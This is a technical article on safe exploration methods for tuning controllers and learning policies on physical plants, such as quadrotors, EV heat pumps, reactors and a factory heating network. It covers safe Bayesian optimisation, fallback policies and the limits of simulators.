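Safe Bayesian optimisation tests a new setting only if earlier tests imply that it is safe. It usually tunes a few parameters of an existing controller, such as its gains, and each test is a complete run. In the version by Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, a Gaussian process predicts the performance of every setting $\theta$ with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The method may test $\theta$ only if

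$$\mu(\theta)-\beta\,\sigma(\theta)\ \ge\ J_{\min},$$

where $J_{\min}$ is the lowest acceptable performance and $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. Among the permitted settings, it considers those that might be the best and those whose test might prove further settings safe. It then tests the most uncertain of these and updates the model.

The search must start from a setting that engineers know to be safe, and $J_{\min}$ must lie below that setting's performance, because otherwise no neighbouring setting could pass. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two gains of a small quadrotor's position controller, choosing from 10,000 combinations, some of which would certainly have crashed it. In 30 experiments, no tested setting fell below $J_{\min}$, and the final controller responded faster and more smoothly than the first. The researchers say ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with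 an unstable controller.

The method can only reach settings connected to its starting point. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes antennas, states this limit. In the example of the fan that vibrates dangerously at 55% speed, a search that starts at 40% would stop below 55% and never reach 70%, which is safe.

### The smoothness assumption

A test provides information about nearby parameter values only if performance changes gradually. Berkenkamp and colleagues encoded this assumption in the kernel, assuming that a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain could make a large difference to performance. Most implementations set $\beta$ to a constant such as 2 or 3, which gives up the formal guarantee. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that reported safety violations after the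 Gaussian process's settings were chosen incorrectly.

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* argues that engineers can't currently derive the complexity bound needed for a valid $\beta$ from what they usually know about a plant. It proposes a rule that needs only the function's maximum slope and the maximum measurement error.

Suppose a tank has a temperature limit of 70 °C and currently peaks at 62 °C, measured to within 0.5 °C. If the peak can rise by at most 2 °C for each degree of setpoint, the engineers can safely raise the setpoint by up to $(70-62.5)/2=3.75$ °C. If the peak at the new setpoint is 66 °C, the next step can be at most 1.75 °C. The steps shrink as the tank approaches its limit.

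The rule is only as reliable as the assumed slope. If a side reaction beyond the recorded range makes the peak rise by 5 °C per degree, the first test could reach about 81 °C.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the complexity bound from the tests and deliberately errs on the high side. In a small example, its method explored safely, while the standard algorithm was either too cautious or unsafe. The method also tuned a real pendulum on a rotating arm. But the estimate still depends on the assumption that the function is not much rougher at untested settings than at tested ones.

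### A heat pump on a test bench

Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025), in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, applied cautious exploration to the heat pump that cools an electric vehicle's cabin. The policy chose how far to cool the refrigerant below its condensation temperature, and the pressure after the compressor had to stay below 21 bar. Starting from a safe setting, the method tries settings half a degree higher and lower to learn which direction raises the pressure. It then moves towards the limit in steps that shrink as the measured pressure approaches 21 bar.

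On a vehicle test bench, the method tried eight settings and stayed within the pressure limit. It settled on 15.3 °C, compared with a true optimum of 14.4 °C, and came within 2% of the best achievable performance. A second trial with a limit of 19 bar gave a similar result. In both trials the optimum was well inside the limit, so they hardly tested how the method behaves when the best setting is close to the limit.

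In a more demanding simulated case, the best setting was 24.0 °C and the pressure reached its limit at 25 °C. The method stopped at 23.7 °C because of a safety margin of one bar, which reduced performance by only 0.1%. It needed 18 experiments and 1.5 hours. Random exploration needed 25 experiments and exploration driven by uncertainty alone needed 22, and both violated the pressure limit.

Garg and colleagues assume that pressure rises or falls steadily with the setting and that an existing controller brings the plant to a steady state after every change. A reactor in thermal runaway never reaches a steady state, so the method doesn't apply to it.

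### Exploring with a policy to fall back on

Newer methods extend this idea from a few parameters to whole policies. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy trained on offline data or in a simulator. A new policy explores, and the cautious one takes over when the risk becomes too high. At step $t$ the new policy's action goes ahead only if

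$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)\ <\ d,$$

where $c_\tau$ is the safety cost at step $\tau$ and $d$ is the budget for the run. $Q_c$ is the predicted cost of taking the action and then handing over to the cautious policy, with a surcharge wherever the dynamics model is uncertain. Ignoring the discount, suppose the budget is 1 and the run has already cost 0.3. An action with $Q_c=0.5$ may go ahead, but one with $Q_c=0.8$ triggers the handover.

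Unlike ordinary alarms, this check considers whether the fallback will still work after the next action. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every round. A budget for expected cost is a weaker constraint than a temperature that the plant must never exceed. The proof also assumes that the cautious policy is safe for every plant consistent with the initial knowledge, which may not be true of a plant's old controller in states where it has never operated.

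Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead draw many possible dynamics models and require the policy to meet the safety constraint in all of them. The policy explores only when simply pursuing reward would provide too little information. Safety follows if at least one sampled model is close enough to the real plant. With $n$ state variables, this happens with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of samples is at least

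$$M=\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-n(B^2/2+\phi)}\big)},$$

where $B$ bounds the error of the initial model and $\phi$ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. For five state variables, $B=2$, $\phi=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 10 million models. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in their experiments, which included real hardware, but the guarantee doesn't cover those smaller numbers. They also state that without prior knowledge of the dynamics, no policy can be certified as safe.

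### Testing near the limit

The main argument for deliberate tests near the limit is that they are informative. Suppose each measurement has noise of 0.05 in the invented reactor whose heat release doubles every 10 K. Distinguishing the true curve from a straight line with 95% reliability then takes roughly 400 measurements between 340 and 344 K, about 21 at 346 K, and one at 350 K. The measurement at 350 K would still not reveal a side reaction that starts at 355 K.

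The cost of a test depends mostly on what happens if it goes wrong. If a better controller would save €50,000 a year for five years, a test that could cause €10 million of damage is worth running only if the chance of damage is below 2.5%. Engineers have to estimate that chance from the physics of the plant, or arrange the test so that a failure does little harm.

Failures on a test bench do little harm, so a search there can permit some of them. Stenger and colleagues describe methods that require only the final setting to meet the constraints, and others that allow a fixed number of violations along the way. Chemical engineers can use a pilot plant, but a small tank has more cooling surface per litre than a large one, so a setting that is safe in the small tank may overheat the large one.

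Raising the temperature slowly limits the danger on the full-size plant. In the simple tank model, full cooling immediately stops a rise of 1 °C per minute, even at 69 °C. Slow tests can therefore cover temperatures close to 70 °C at little risk. They don't show how the tank responds when a failed pump makes it heat up quickly, and no owner would want to cause that deliberately as a test.

### When a simulator can stand in

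A simulator can supply such cases if its equations are based on knowledge that also holds beyond the limit. For example, chemists can measure the heat release of a small sample at 370 K in a laboratory, and engineers can combine the result with a heat balance for the full-size tank. A simulator fitted only to the plant's own records adds no information beyond the limit, because it extrapolates like any other learned model.

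Even a carefully built simulator can give misleading results within normal operation. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy for the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. Its simulator combined physical models with the plant's control logic. After calibration on real data, the simulator's error over two days was 6% for electrical energy and 5% for gas.

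| | Simulation, rule-based | Simulation, learned policy | Real plant, rule-based | Real plant, learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |

The learned policy was 18% cheaper than the rule-based controller in simulation but 4% more expensive on the real plant, where it also supplied heat less reliably. The real trials lasted only three days each and began from different states, so the 4% difference could be due to chance. The rule-based controller limited the risk by taking over whenever the storage temperature left its permitted range.

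Lademann and colleagues add that such a simulator takes considerable effort to build, that manufacturers often don't disclose how their components' local controllers work, and that the plant keeps changing. For these reasons, they plan to study offline reinforcement learning. They say that learning on the plant itself would require safe exploration.

A simulator is more useful for safety if engineers can bound its error. Suppose the invented reactor's simulator predicts a heat release of 2 units at 350 K, and the engineers know this is wrong by at most 20%. The real release is then at most 2.4 units. Removing each unit requires a temperature difference of 6 K between the tank and the coolant, so coolant below 335.6 K is certain to cool the tank. Without the error bound, the engineers would have accepted coolant up to 338 K. The 20% bound has to come from laboratory measurements or tests at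 higher temperatures.
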